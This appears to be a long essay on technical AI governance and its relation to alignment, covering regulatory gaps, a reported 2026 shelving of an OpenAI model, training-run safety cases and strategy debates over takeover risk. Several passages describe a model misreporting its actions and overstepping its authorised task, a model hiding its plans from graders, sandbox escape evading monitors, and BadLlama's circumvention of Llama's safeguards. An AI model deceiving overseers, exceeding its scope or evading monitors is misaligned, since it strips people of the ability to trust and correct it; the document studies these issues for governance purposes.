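In a companion paper, *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) covered the same subject, starting from the law. They read the EU's AI Act, two American documents (the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI) and two Chinese regulations, on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes (2022). They picked out passages that require something technical, sorted them into data, compute, models and outputs, and compared each requirement with what researchers could do at the time.

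The EU and the US both asked developers to report large training runs, but nobody had a method for verifying whether anyone was training a large model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but for many kinds of risk no evaluation existed. The US executive order asked how companies protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Proposed protections, such as weights that destroy themselves when stolen, were far from ready for use.

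The American Blueprint says that people should have agency over how others use their data. But people outside the company that develops a language model usually can't find out whether their data was in the training set, and even those who know it was can rarely learn what difference it made. Privacy rules faced a similar obstacle, because hostile prompts could get language models to reveal personal information and no robust defence existed. The Blueprint also promises protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems", but no one could reliably stop a language model from making things up. Nor could anyone reliably detect AI-generated content unless the generator had added a hidden signal, called a watermark.

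The survey is limited evidence because it covers only five documents and gives examples of gaps without counting how many requirements were feasible. It also describes the requirements as they stood in 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so some of the American requirements no longer exist.

One of the gaps differs from the rest because better engineering would not close it. The AI Act requires training data with appropriate statistical properties and attention to possible bias, but the paper objects that no universally accepted definition of fairness exists. Suppose a hiring tool makes no mistakes, and 50 per cent of applicants in one group and 30 per cent in another are qualified. The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, since both are zero, but unfair if it means selecting the same share of each group. An engineer can measure both properties,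 but a legislator or a court has to decide which one the law requires.

Reuel and colleagues conclude from the gaps that governments need targeted technical research and more technical staff, and they call for tighter integration of the AI research community with AI governance. The gaps are good evidence for the need for research and staff, but weaker evidence for integration, because a government can commission a tool from a laboratory that has no other contact with policy.

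### Telling this work apart from alignment

The 2022 essay proposes that work counts as technical AI governance if it is technical, or draws heavily on technical expertise, and if it improves AI's trajectory mainly by making governance interventions more likely to succeed. This excludes work that helps mainly by solving technical safety problems or by building up the communities concerned with those problems. According to a footnote, success includes giving decision-makers the knowledge to develop better interventions, so the definition covers forecasting as well as chip design. When the essay appeared, one expert estimated that the equivalent of only 8 to 15 full-time people were doing such work with large-scale risks in mind.

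Reuel and colleagues set nearly the same boundary for their field. They exclude work that aims directly at improving the safety of AI systems. Their grid does include models that resist harmful modification and methods for making a model unlearn something, both of which change the model itself, but only where these measures support governance.

The test works best for classifying uses of a tool and badly for classifying the tool itself. A developer who uses a detector for lying models to find out why training went wrong is doing alignment research, while an auditor who uses the same detector to check the developer's assurances is doing technical governance. An update to the essay added model evaluations and AI control to its list of governance work, though Ngo's grid had put control near the corner he called alignment research. Neither classification is wrong, because control techniques can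 keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage and regulators can also require their use.

Some people think technical skill now does the most good in this middle ground. One advocate, who builds evaluation tools, argues that safety work inside a company doesn't change the company's incentives, while engineers who move into politics give up what they are best at. Technology can change the incentives by making conduct measurable or by making good conduct cheap. Once infrared imaging had made methane leaks visible from space, the EU could demand satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Machines that simulate road resistance let regulators measure fuel efficiency repeatably and so set enforceable standards for cars. Cheap pasteurisation made safe milk standard.

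For AI, the advocate wants public tests for deception and sycophancy, reliable accounting of compute, and cheaper audits. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. Companies also hesitate to give auditors access to their models because they fear losing trade secrets. A secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, could let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it.

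The historical cases are all successes, and they support the argument about cost better than the one about measurement. Scientists have measured atmospheric carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, but emissions kept rising for decades, and the advocate credits cheap wind and solar power with most of the progress since. As one reader of the argument pointed out, measuring a model's behaviour is also not enough to hold anyone to account for it. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it generates more text rather than a record of what it computed. The comparison with alignment research also rests on a guess that governments will use the tools. The 2022 essay leans towards the advocate's view, but it assumes that governance interventions usually achieve more than direct safety work, and it calls that assumption debatable.

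### GPT-6.1 Astra: alignment tests before a release

Alignment test results led OpenAI to shelve a major release in September 2026. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor during internal testing. In some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

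The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less prone to what Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. The two results may be connected, since a model that refuses to give up has more chances to overstep, but neither report says so. Jain said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

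Counting how often the model left its scope, misreported its actions or gave up is measurement. Someone has to define "scope" and "deceptive" first, but then another team could run the same tests and compare its counts. Setting the bar is a decision about acceptable risk. Suppose the old model overstepped in one task out of 500 and the new one in one out of 200, while the new one finished a fifth more of the hard tasks. At a million tasks a day, the new model would overstep 5,000 times instead of 2,000. OpenAI could not determine through further testing whether the extra finished work justifies the extra 3,000 incidents. That depends on how bad the incidents are, who suffers from them and whether those people agreed to the risk.

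OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on severe risks, formally separates expert advice from decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. In the press accounts of Astra, Jain names the model's failings but gives no figure for the threshold it had to meet. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presented Astra as an example of holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI set those standards itself, and a regulator could have set them higher or lower while accepting the same test results.

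### Safety cases: alignment evidence before training

On the day it shelved Astra, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal about an earlier stage. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.)

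*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces their use to older, safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to use them for the most advanced AI models, equates being "safe enough" with not posing "unacceptable risk". Because the definition includes a judgement about acceptability, evidence alone can't complete a safety case.

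In a toy example, a developer claims that another month of training is acceptably safe. It estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the model seriously tries to escape during the month, a 1 in 20 chance that such an attempt gets out of the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model runs), and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitor misses it. If the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, the risk of an undetected escape is 1 in 20,000. If any flaw that lets the model out of the sandbox also makes the monitor miss the escape, the risk is 1 in 2,000. Engineers can investigate which estimate is closer to the truth, but whoever has the authority to impose the risk on other people should decide whether 1 in 20,000 is acceptable.

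Deciding who bears the burden of proof is also a choice about risk. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out either that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could deliberately underperform in tests. Such a model might be harmless, and requiring a safety case anyway puts the burden of proof on the developer.

OpenAI had been moving in this direction for months. The 2025 framework already required safeguards during development for a model with "Critical" capabilities, even if the company did not plan to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test. The next month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and early signs that Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, might reach the Critical level in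 cybersecurity. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. The September text would turn this kind of pause into a general condition.

The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that developers should clean their training tasks so that models do not earn rewards by cheating, and should track whether models recognise tests, with "blocking thresholds". Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning. This last rule fits Baker and colleagues' finding that a model penalised for its thoughts kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. Their alignment experiment gives a reason for the rule, and a peer could check the experiment without any view on policy.

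*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI issues safety guidelines for AI training"), by the Chinese journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of who decides whether a training run goes ahead. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for holes in its argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

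| Part of the process | What people measure or estimate | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | How often the model recognises a test or exploits a flaw in a task | The rate that blocks the run |
| Containment | Which attacks on the sandbox succeed | Whether to train when undiscovered gaps may remain |
| Monitoring | The share of known kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor catches | The share it may miss, and how long an alert may go unanswered |
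| Review | The risk, once in the safety case and again in the dissent report | Whether to veto the run |

If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Whoever chose the deadline already weighed the risk, so no one weighs it again at that moment. Developers can measure a monitor's success only on the kinds of misbehaviour they know about, so the monitoring figure may not hold for other kinds.

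The voting rule also affects how much risk the company takes on the same evidence. Suppose three reviewers would each independently object to one run in ten. If any one of them could stop a run, about 27 per cent of runs would stop. If stopping a run took a majority, fewer than 3 per cent would. The difference would be smaller in practice, because real reviewers read the same documents and would agree more often. Machine learning expertise doesn't help decide which rule is right.

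The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, three days after it published guidelines that it was still putting into practice. The guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company, and everyone with a veto is an OpenAI employee. According to 卜, the company's oversight bodies would see the safety cases, and auditors would get enough access to check them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

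OpenAI's leaders have since suggested industry-wide limits with the same division of labour. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common standards that cap how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The company thinks society should decide how far to let AI go.

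The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures, which come from internal code. Society could therefore agree on a limit and still be unable to tell who had crossed it. This is a problem for technical governance in the same sense as the compute threshold.

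### Whose values should a system follow?

Test results don't settle how much risk to accept, or what the system should be designed to do and for whom. Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach, which treats a technology and the society around it as one system, argue that the choice of purpose cannot be left to engineers. People disagree about what counts as a good answer or a fair decision, and a company that chooses one view in its training data makes that choice for millions of users who never authorized it to do so.

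Their research agenda starts from harms as people experience them. Reuel and colleagues cite a taxonomy, built by Renee Shelby and others from 172 papers, that distinguishes representational harms (such as demeaning stereotypes), allocative harms (such as a loan unfairly refused), poorer service for some groups, harms between people and harms to society at large. Testing the model alone will miss many of these. For example, a score that is harmless as advice to a loan officer can cause harm once the bank uses it to decide automatically. Researchers on this agenda study both the model and the institution that uses it, and ask who took part in designing the model and who can contest its decisions. They also warn against "techno-solutionism", the habit of answering political problems with technical fixes that are under no democratic control.

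Alignment researchers can reply that the methods for aligning a model are separable from the values it is aligned to. In Christiano's definition, the operator H may be anyone. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles, and somebody else can write the list. It might reflect China's 2021 regulation, which tells providers of recommendation algorithms to keep to "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", or a hospital's wish that its chatbot put patients' privacy first. A researcher can measure how faithfully a model follows either list without approving of it. Reuel and colleagues assess the Chinese rule this way, pointing out that methods for instilling values are imperfect and that users can get around them, without evaluating the values themselves.

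This reply holds when somebody has already written down the target, but it is weaker when the method has to construct the target from the judgements of people who disagree. Suppose that raters score two answers to a question about assisted dying on a scale from 0 to 10. Sixty per cent of them mildly prefer the first answer, giving it 6 and the second 5. The other 40 per cent strongly prefer the second, giving it 9 and the first 2. The first answer wins by majority vote, but the second has the higher average score, 6.6 against 4.4. A programmer who picks one of these formulas has decided whether a minority's strong preference should outweigh a majority's mild one, perhaps while thinking of the choice as a detail of the training code.

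Even then, part of the work can be separated. A mathematician can prove which formulas ignore minorities and which reward people for exaggerating, and let others choose between them. The choice of raters is harder to separate in this way. Reuel and colleagues list the evaluation of preference data, including how representative it is, among their open problems, and nobody can measure representativeness until someone has specified whom the data should represent.

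## How much does good strategy depend on knowing how hard alignment is?

In January 2018, Ben Pace and Paul Christiano disagreed in two short comments about how much an AI strategist needs to know about alignment. They were commenting on *Global online debate on the governance of AI* (CarolineJ, 2018), which invited LessWrong readers to help a think tank draft policy proposals. Pace, who helped run LessWrong, replied that strategy without a deep technical understanding of alignment is misguided. He wrote that a person's models of the alignment problem, and their uncertainty about it, "determine ~90% of the variance in strategy". Christiano didn't think that was true of most groups.

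Pace gave the example of people asking whether industry should be allowed to create AI, which is a question about authority. He thought it more useful to ask whether a company's leaders have a deep "security mindset", roughly the habit of assuming that a system will fail in ways nobody has thought of yet. That question narrows attention to the few projects that could produce an aligned system. If there are so few, much of the strategy is to help them and keep other projects from creating AI first.

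Christiano replied that people who agree about how hard alignment is still disagree hugely about strategy. He thought more of the disagreement came from views about what groups might agree to, how different kinds of conflict unfold, and what happens inside an organisation that is only nominally committed to safety. For example, two strategists may both believe that alignment needs ten more years of research. One works on a treaty between the US and China because she expects them to sign it and keep it, while the other expects both to cheat and so wants the most careful developer to have the longest possible lead.

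A small example shows what they disagreed about. Suppose four strategists want to delay the most advanced AI by 0, 2, 8 and 10 years. The average is 5 years, and the variance (the average squared distance from 5) is 17. If the two who want short delays think alignment is easy and the two who want long ones think it is hard, the groups average 1 and 9 years. The difference between the groups then accounts for 16 of the 17, or 94 per cent of the variance, as Pace would expect. But if the two who think alignment is easy want 0 and 8 years, and the two who think it is hard want 2 and 10, the groups average 4 and 6 years, and the difference between them accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance.

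Neither man had surveyed any strategists, so the 90 per cent is a figure of speech. They also meant slightly different things. Pace was referring to a person's whole model of the problem, including which kinds of project could solve it, while Christiano held only the difficulty fixed. A third commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought alignment was not yet relevant to current policy because nobody knew how it should inform policy, whereas the question of whose values to build into AI was becoming very relevant. His view of alignment was reasonable in 2018 but is harder to defend now that OpenAI has shelved a major release because of alignment tests.

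The difficulty of alignment matters for planning if the best strategy changes with it. Even a good survey would not show how much strategists need to know about that difficulty. If every strategist believed that alignment was hard, that belief would explain none of the differences between their plans, yet all the plans might be wrong if alignment turned out to be easy.

### Wei Dai and the private documents

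In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, suspected that many governance researchers had made an assumption about how hard alignment is without discussing it. He had heard that much strategy discussion was private, partly because ideas take a while to become papers and partly because people feared that publishing some of them would do harm. He then got access to a sample of the private documents, and all of them seemed to be based on the assumption that developers could build an AI system that was both safe and competitive with unsafe rivals if they invested a reasonable amount in safety. On that assumption, the main task for governance was to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which some developers skimp on safety to get ahead.

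Technical researchers were less sure. Dai thought their discussions suggested that no feasible amount of investment might be enough to produce such a system, in which case the world would at some point have to coordinate to stop, limit or slow AI.

These two views imply different laws. If safety adds 10 per cent to the cost of a system, a government can require every developer to pay it, so that none falls behind the others. If no amount of spending makes a competitive system safe, that requirement won't work, and the government has to restrict the systems themselves.

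Dai called his sample small but thought it at least somewhat representative. The documents were private, so his readers could not check them, but he asked whether his impression was right. One said it matched what they had seen of governance researchers who weren't very involved in technical work, except the philosopher Nick Bostrom. This is weak evidence for how common the assumption was, but it does show that some people were basing plans on it.

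Dai also asked how to close the gap. One suggestion was to convince technical researchers at places such as OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute that safe, competitive AI was impossible, and ask them to tell their governance colleagues. Dai doubted this would work. He knew of at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think the task, or at least the organisation's approach, was too difficult. Another had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would ever contribute to a safe, competitive system, but as far as he knew, they had not written this publicly. He thought most safety researchers probably didn't see it as their job to produce evidence of difficulty, and that if a few did speak up, governance researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers.

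Dai preferred a private forum where researchers could voice such doubts frankly and would be expected to. Another participant had a very different impression of the researchers but dropped the subject, thinking that the two of them could settle the disagreement only by discussing particular people. Anyone outside the private forum would have had to take its members' reports on trust, which was also the weakness of Dai's evidence.

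One respondent estimated a 10 per cent chance that transformative general AI would arrive within 20 years, and a 6 per cent chance that it would arrive in a form people could not correct. So he thought that such AI, if it came soon, would more likely than not be uncorrectable, which is close to Dai's pessimism. But he put the chance of the extreme cooperation Dai wanted at only about 5 per cent. He wanted more people to work on it, but was also happy for a sizeable share of governance researchers to keep working on milder measures that were more likely to happen and would build the researchers' credibility. As in the pattern Christiano had described, he accepted much of the technical worry but drew a different plan from it because of what he expected governments to do.

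### Three strategies, with the timeline held fixed

A later comparison of governance strategies tests the question more directly by varying the difficulty of alignment and the time available separately. It covers three strategies. Under *cooperative development*, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who use their lead to build aligned systems that defend against dangerous ones. Several developers remain, and nobody seeks a monopoly. Under *strategic advantage*, the US or a small alliance takes over or closely directs its AI companies and tries to win the race. Under a *global moratorium*, states jointly slow or pause development above some level of capability, mainly by controlling large training runs and the chips they need.

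At the easy end of this scale of alignment difficulty, current methods keep working up to superintelligence. At the hard end, any system trained by deep learning develops power-seeking goals once it is capable enough, whatever its developers do. The timeline is the time until AI can fully replace a human remote worker in any economically or scientifically relevant task.

| Time available | Alignment is easy | Moderately hard | Very hard |
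|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely short | Perhaps a moratorium | Perhaps a moratorium | Moratorium |
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Moratorium, at least below about 10 years |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

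Suppose eight years remain. If alignment is easy, many developers can build trustworthy systems, which will outnumber the dangerous ones and help defend against them. Ordinary regulation and partnerships between companies and governments may be enough.

If alignment is moderately hard, some systems will pretend to be aligned because pretending serves their goals. A regulator who can't tell which systems are pretending can't enforce a standard by testing. Governments could build institutions able to act quickly on ambiguous evidence, or they could bring development into one central project, which could spend as much on alignment as it wants. But other countries may race against the central project, and if it fails, there is no other project to fall back on.

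If alignment is very hard, winning the race to build advanced AI is worthless, because any system capable enough to matter will have hostile goals, whoever builds it. The paper calls this a "suicide race" and recommends a moratorium.

With eight years left, the recommendation changes at least once and perhaps twice as the assumed difficulty of alignment rises. With 30 years left it doesn't change, because there is time for cooperation to mature and for new approaches to alignment to appear. With very little time left, a moratorium may be the best choice even if alignment is easy, since a society with no time to adapt is also exposed to misuse and war. Pace's claim therefore looks strongest if advanced AI is roughly three to fifteen years away. Many people in the field expect that timeline, which may be why the claim sounded right to him.

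The comparison is less informative about Christiano's side of the argument. It assumes that a reader starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies and that all three are feasible in principle. It ranks them by how easily advocates could persuade governments to adopt them, with cooperative development first and a moratorium last, but leaves this ranking out of the recommendations. This holds constant most of what Christiano thought mattered, so the recommendations naturally depend on how hard alignment is and how much time there is. They are also based on judgement rather than a model or data.

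The feasibility of a moratorium could easily change the answer. The authors think a failed moratorium may be much worse than none, because it could slow the most careful developers and leave the others alone. Suppose that alignment is very hard, and the world's chance of avoiding catastrophe is 10 per cent under cooperative development, 60 per cent under a moratorium that holds, and 5 per cent under one that fails. Attempting a moratorium is then the better choice if it has more than about a 9 per cent chance of holding. If alignment is only moderately hard and the three figures are 70, 85 and 50 per cent, the moratorium needs more than about a 57 per cent chance of holding. The numbers are invented, but they show why a strategist needs to consider both the difficulty of alignment and the feasibility of a moratorium. In this example, a pessimist about alignment should attempt a moratorium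 even if it will probably fail, while someone less pessimistic should first find out whether it would hold.

Convincing evidence that alignment is hard would make a moratorium easier to obtain as well as more desirable. Governments are more likely to accept a moratorium, and less likely to cheat on it, if they believe that an advanced system would turn on whoever built it.

### Greenblatt's estimates

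Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated how much a serious political effort would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by a think-tank head who wants more advocacy, reports his figures. Greenblatt's Plan D is roughly today's world, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In his Plan A, states slow AI down through a strong, well-enforced international agreement. He tentatively put the risk at about 45 per cent under Plan D and about 7 per cent under Plan A, a relative cut of 84 per cent.

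Greenblatt later revised the benefit downwards. He co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI down, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A footnote to the advocacy essay gives his risk estimates from that project as about 45 per cent under Plan D and 19 per cent under Plan A, a cut of 58 per cent. It adds that the earlier cut of 84 per cent would require a near-ideal Plan A. Plan A still lowers the risk in the new estimates, but the risk that remains is almost three times his first figure.

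These numbers are one informed person's judgement. No AI has taken over and no government has tried Plan A, so there are no past cases to base them on. The essay relies on Greenblatt because of his excellent record in forecasting what AI systems can do, but forecasting how treaties hold or how systems with hostile goals behave is a different skill. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports separate estimates from Greenblatt's co-author Eli Lifland, who says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than racing, sabotaging China, or having the leading laboratory spend part of its lead on safety. The ranking deserves more weight than the percentages, though Greenblatt and Lifland worked on the plan together, so their agreement on the ranking is not independent confirmation.

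An average like Greenblatt's also hides how the benefit depends on alignment. The following breakdown is invented, but it reproduces his later totals.

| Difficulty of alignment | Probability | Takeover risk, Plan D | Takeover risk, Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Moderate | 40% | 60% | 10% |
| Very hard | 20% | 95% | 70% |
| Average | | 45% | 19% |

If this breakdown were right, someone certain that alignment was easy would expect an enormous diplomatic effort to reduce takeover risk by only 3 percentage points. Someone certain that it was moderately hard would expect a reduction of 50 points. Someone certain that it was very hard would expect a reduction of 25 points, which would still leave a 70 per cent risk, and would probably want a longer halt instead of Plan A.

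The six authors' actual estimates differ in a similar way. Hamamoto reports that their estimates of takeover risk in a race run from 45 per cent (Greenblatt) to 90 per cent (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project). If the leading laboratory spends part of its lead on safety, Greenblatt puts the risk at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at about 70. Under Plan A, all the individual estimates lie between 19 and 30 per cent. Greenblatt therefore expects most of the reduction to come from a single careful laboratory, with the treaty adding almost nothing, while Kokotajlo expects most of it to come from the treaty. The figures don't all rest on the same assumptions, so a gap of one percentage point isn't meaningful, but the contrast between Greenblatt and Kokotajlo is too large to be explained by different definitions.

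Yet both men endorse the same recommendation. They can agree on Plan A because it has other attractions, such as a lower risk of war and less opportunity for a president or chief executive to seize power with AI. Their agreement is only weak evidence against Pace, since people who rejected Plan A would not have spent a year writing it up.

The authors compare Plan A with Plan S, an indefinite halt, and think Plan S might be better. According to Hamamoto, they conclude that the choice depends on how durable a US-China deal would be and how hard alignment is. Christiano stressed questions like the first, and the second is Pace's question.

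An exchange under the announcement of *AI 2040* shows how hard it is to separate disagreements about alignment from disagreements about feasibility. One reader wanted a longer halt so that people could learn to raise human intelligence and leave the problem to their wiser successors. He guessed that his underlying disagreement with Kokotajlo was about alignment, which he thought people might understand less well than the ancient Greeks understood how to land on the moon. Kokotajlo replied that he thought it very unlikely that people could raise the whole population's intelligence as far as the reader had in mind, even within 60 years. If he is right, the reader's plan fails however hard alignment is.

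Some objections are about how powerful superintelligence would be, rather than about alignment or politics. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be close to omnipotent. A strategist who agrees with Lee has little reason to support a worldwide slowdown, even if alignment is very hard, because they would expect a misaligned system to be too weak to take over.

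The AI Futures Project has also reconsidered the order of its plan for reasons unrelated to alignment. In the scenario, an international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, a month after publishing the scenario, the team wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation and then extend it to other countries. Hamamoto reports their argument that slowing American laboratories would also slow China, because China would have fewer capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal.

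### Does the field have to agree?

If nobody knows how hard alignment is, people working on governance might try to settle on one plan anyway or pursue several. A project to map the "strategic perspectives" in long-term AI governance distinguishes three things the field might need. *Strategic clarity* is a detailed account of the technology and the politics that leads to a roadmap for action. *Strategic consensus* means that almost everyone follows the same roadmap. *Strategic coherence* means only that different groups' plans do not catastrophically interfere with one another.

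A group can have clarity without consensus. One institute might have a well-reasoned plan for a moratorium and another an equally well-reasoned plan for cooperative development, each based on its own view of alignment. The mapping project's author sees a case for consensus, since it would avoid tension over what to do, but he thinks a portfolio of clear and different plans could be acceptable or even preferable if they are coherent. The field needs at least one clear account, and he found that existing work, though rich, had not persuaded much of the community.

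A portfolio of strategies makes sense when the main uncertainty is about a fact that nobody controls. If alignment turns out to be easy, the groups that prepared for cooperation will have something ready, and if it turns out to be very hard, so will those that prepared for a halt. A field that settled on one strategy too early would have prepared for only one of these outcomes. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* makes a related argument about single plans. If a plan needs eight independent conditions to hold, and each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance that all eight hold is only 43 per cent. The essay argues for plans that work if any one of several conditions holds. For example, Google's plan relies on an early AI system to help align later ones, and it can succeed if people can align that system, can easily spot that it is misaligned, or don't need it to be aligned. The advantage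 shrinks if the conditions fail together, and they might, because very hard alignment would make the first two both unlikely.

Coherence is harder to achieve than it sounds because the three strategies interfere with one another, so supporters of each can't simply leave the others alone. A half-enforced moratorium can take away the lead that the other two strategies need. A national race for advantage destroys the trust that a treaty or a cooperative regime would depend on.

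Most of the conflicts come later, though, and many early steps serve several strategies. In September 2026 the AI Futures Project recommended more transparency from AI companies, more technical staff in government, tracking of AI chips, enforcement of existing export controls, and research on verification. Regulators in a cooperative regime need to know who is training large models, a government seeking an advantage wants to know where its chips have gone, and a moratorium requires both kinds of information. Some people who think that only an eventual halt can credibly prevent extinction make a similar argument for building an international "off switch" now. The ability to monitor and restrict AI development would also help against terrorism and instability between states, so people who doubt that alignment is hard have reasons to want it. Export controls are a less clear case, because they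 preserve an American lead but could also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

Knowing how hard alignment is matters more when a step is harder to reverse. The three-strategy comparison treats cooperative development as the default partly because a government can tighten it into a moratorium, or switch to a national project, if the evidence on alignment gets worse. A government that starts a race and learns two years later that alignment is very hard can't easily change course, because it has to persuade its rivals to stop too.

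## Does a technical advance help whatever the world does with it?

The value of an alignment result can depend on strategy even when its content doesn't. Andrew Critch (2024) argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that no technical field, including alignment, produces results that help no matter who uses them, because the safety of an idea depends on the human environment it enters. Many researchers would still like to find such a field, so that they could leave corporate ethics and geopolitics to other people.

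His examples are three properties that alignment researchers usually want. A model that obeys its user will also help a user build an unsafe AI, for instance by writing the code. Interpretability tools show developers what they are building, which helps them build it faster. A truthful model gives accurate answers to reckless people too.

Critch also argues that alignment advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use them to ship products and improve their internal tools. But he doesn't treat speed as always harmful, partly because if general AI arrives late, the world may by then have a large stock of chips that a new system could suddenly exploit.

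People can misuse hammers too, so the possibility of misuse shows little about alignment research. Critch's more important claim is that some advances make humanity less safe, and that researchers can't tell which ones without a social model, meaning an account of who will receive a result and what they will do with it. One commenter offered BadLlama as a counterexample. It demonstrates how to get round the safeguards on Meta's Llama model, and he often cited it to make people take risks seriously. Another commenter replied that such work helps because its results are public. If the researchers had given the same results only to a shady company, they would have helped that company get round the safeguards without warning anyone about the risk.

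The best reply came from a critic who agreed with Critch that an obedient AI could destroy the world, but rejected his conclusion. The critic argued that if AI is more likely to destroy the world because nobody can specify a safe goal than because it obeys the wrong people, then research on obedience helps in expectation, perhaps even if it speeds AI up. A researcher could then work on obedience without tracing every way it might be used. On this view, Critch had spelled out what follows from his own beliefs about AI but had not found a logical error in anyone else's.

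Suppose a technique cuts the risk from misaligned AI by 40 per cent and raises the risk from misuse by 40 per cent. Someone who puts the risk from misalignment at 20 per cent and the risk from misuse at 5 per cent expects the total risk to fall from 25 to 19 per cent. Someone who puts misalignment at 5 per cent and misuse at 20 expects it to rise from 25 to 31 per cent.

Critch is therefore right that choosing research requires some view of society, because comparing the risks of misuse and misalignment already involves one. But a rough view is enough unless the two risks look similar in size or a particular recipient is likely to use the result badly.

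### Lowering the alignment tax or getting developers to pay it

Developers may not use a helpful technique if its drawbacks are too great. For example, a company might be willing to give up 5 per cent of a model's performance for safety when the available safeguard would reduce it by 8 per cent. Technical researchers can try to reduce that loss to 5 per cent, which lowers the alignment tax. Governance researchers can look for laws, liability rules or customer requirements that would make the company accept the 8 per cent loss.

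*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the technical remedy as expanding the "Pareto frontier", the set of designs for which improving either safety or performance means losing some of the other. This usually means improving the performance of a safe design. When developers choose between a model that reasons in readable text and one that doesn't, they should measure both the gain in safety and the loss in performance, on tasks as close as possible to real use.

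Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that this way of thinking tacitly assumes developers will sacrifice a limited amount of usefulness and choose the measures that give the most safety in return. Developers may choose differently. If a company adopts only the safeguards that its customers ask about, halving the usefulness lost to some other safeguard may change nothing.

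One advocate of policy work goes further and argues that safety research can do harm while adoption is voluntary. On this view, cautious companies adopt each new safeguard and slow down, while reckless ones ignore it. More capable models attract more investment and help build their successors, so the reckless companies gain ground until one of them leads. The advocate concedes that the weakest premise is perhaps that caution slows a company down. The argument also applies only to safeguards that have this effect, so it is a reason to develop safeguards that slow companies less as well as a reason to make safeguards compulsory.

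### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would choose when competing to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

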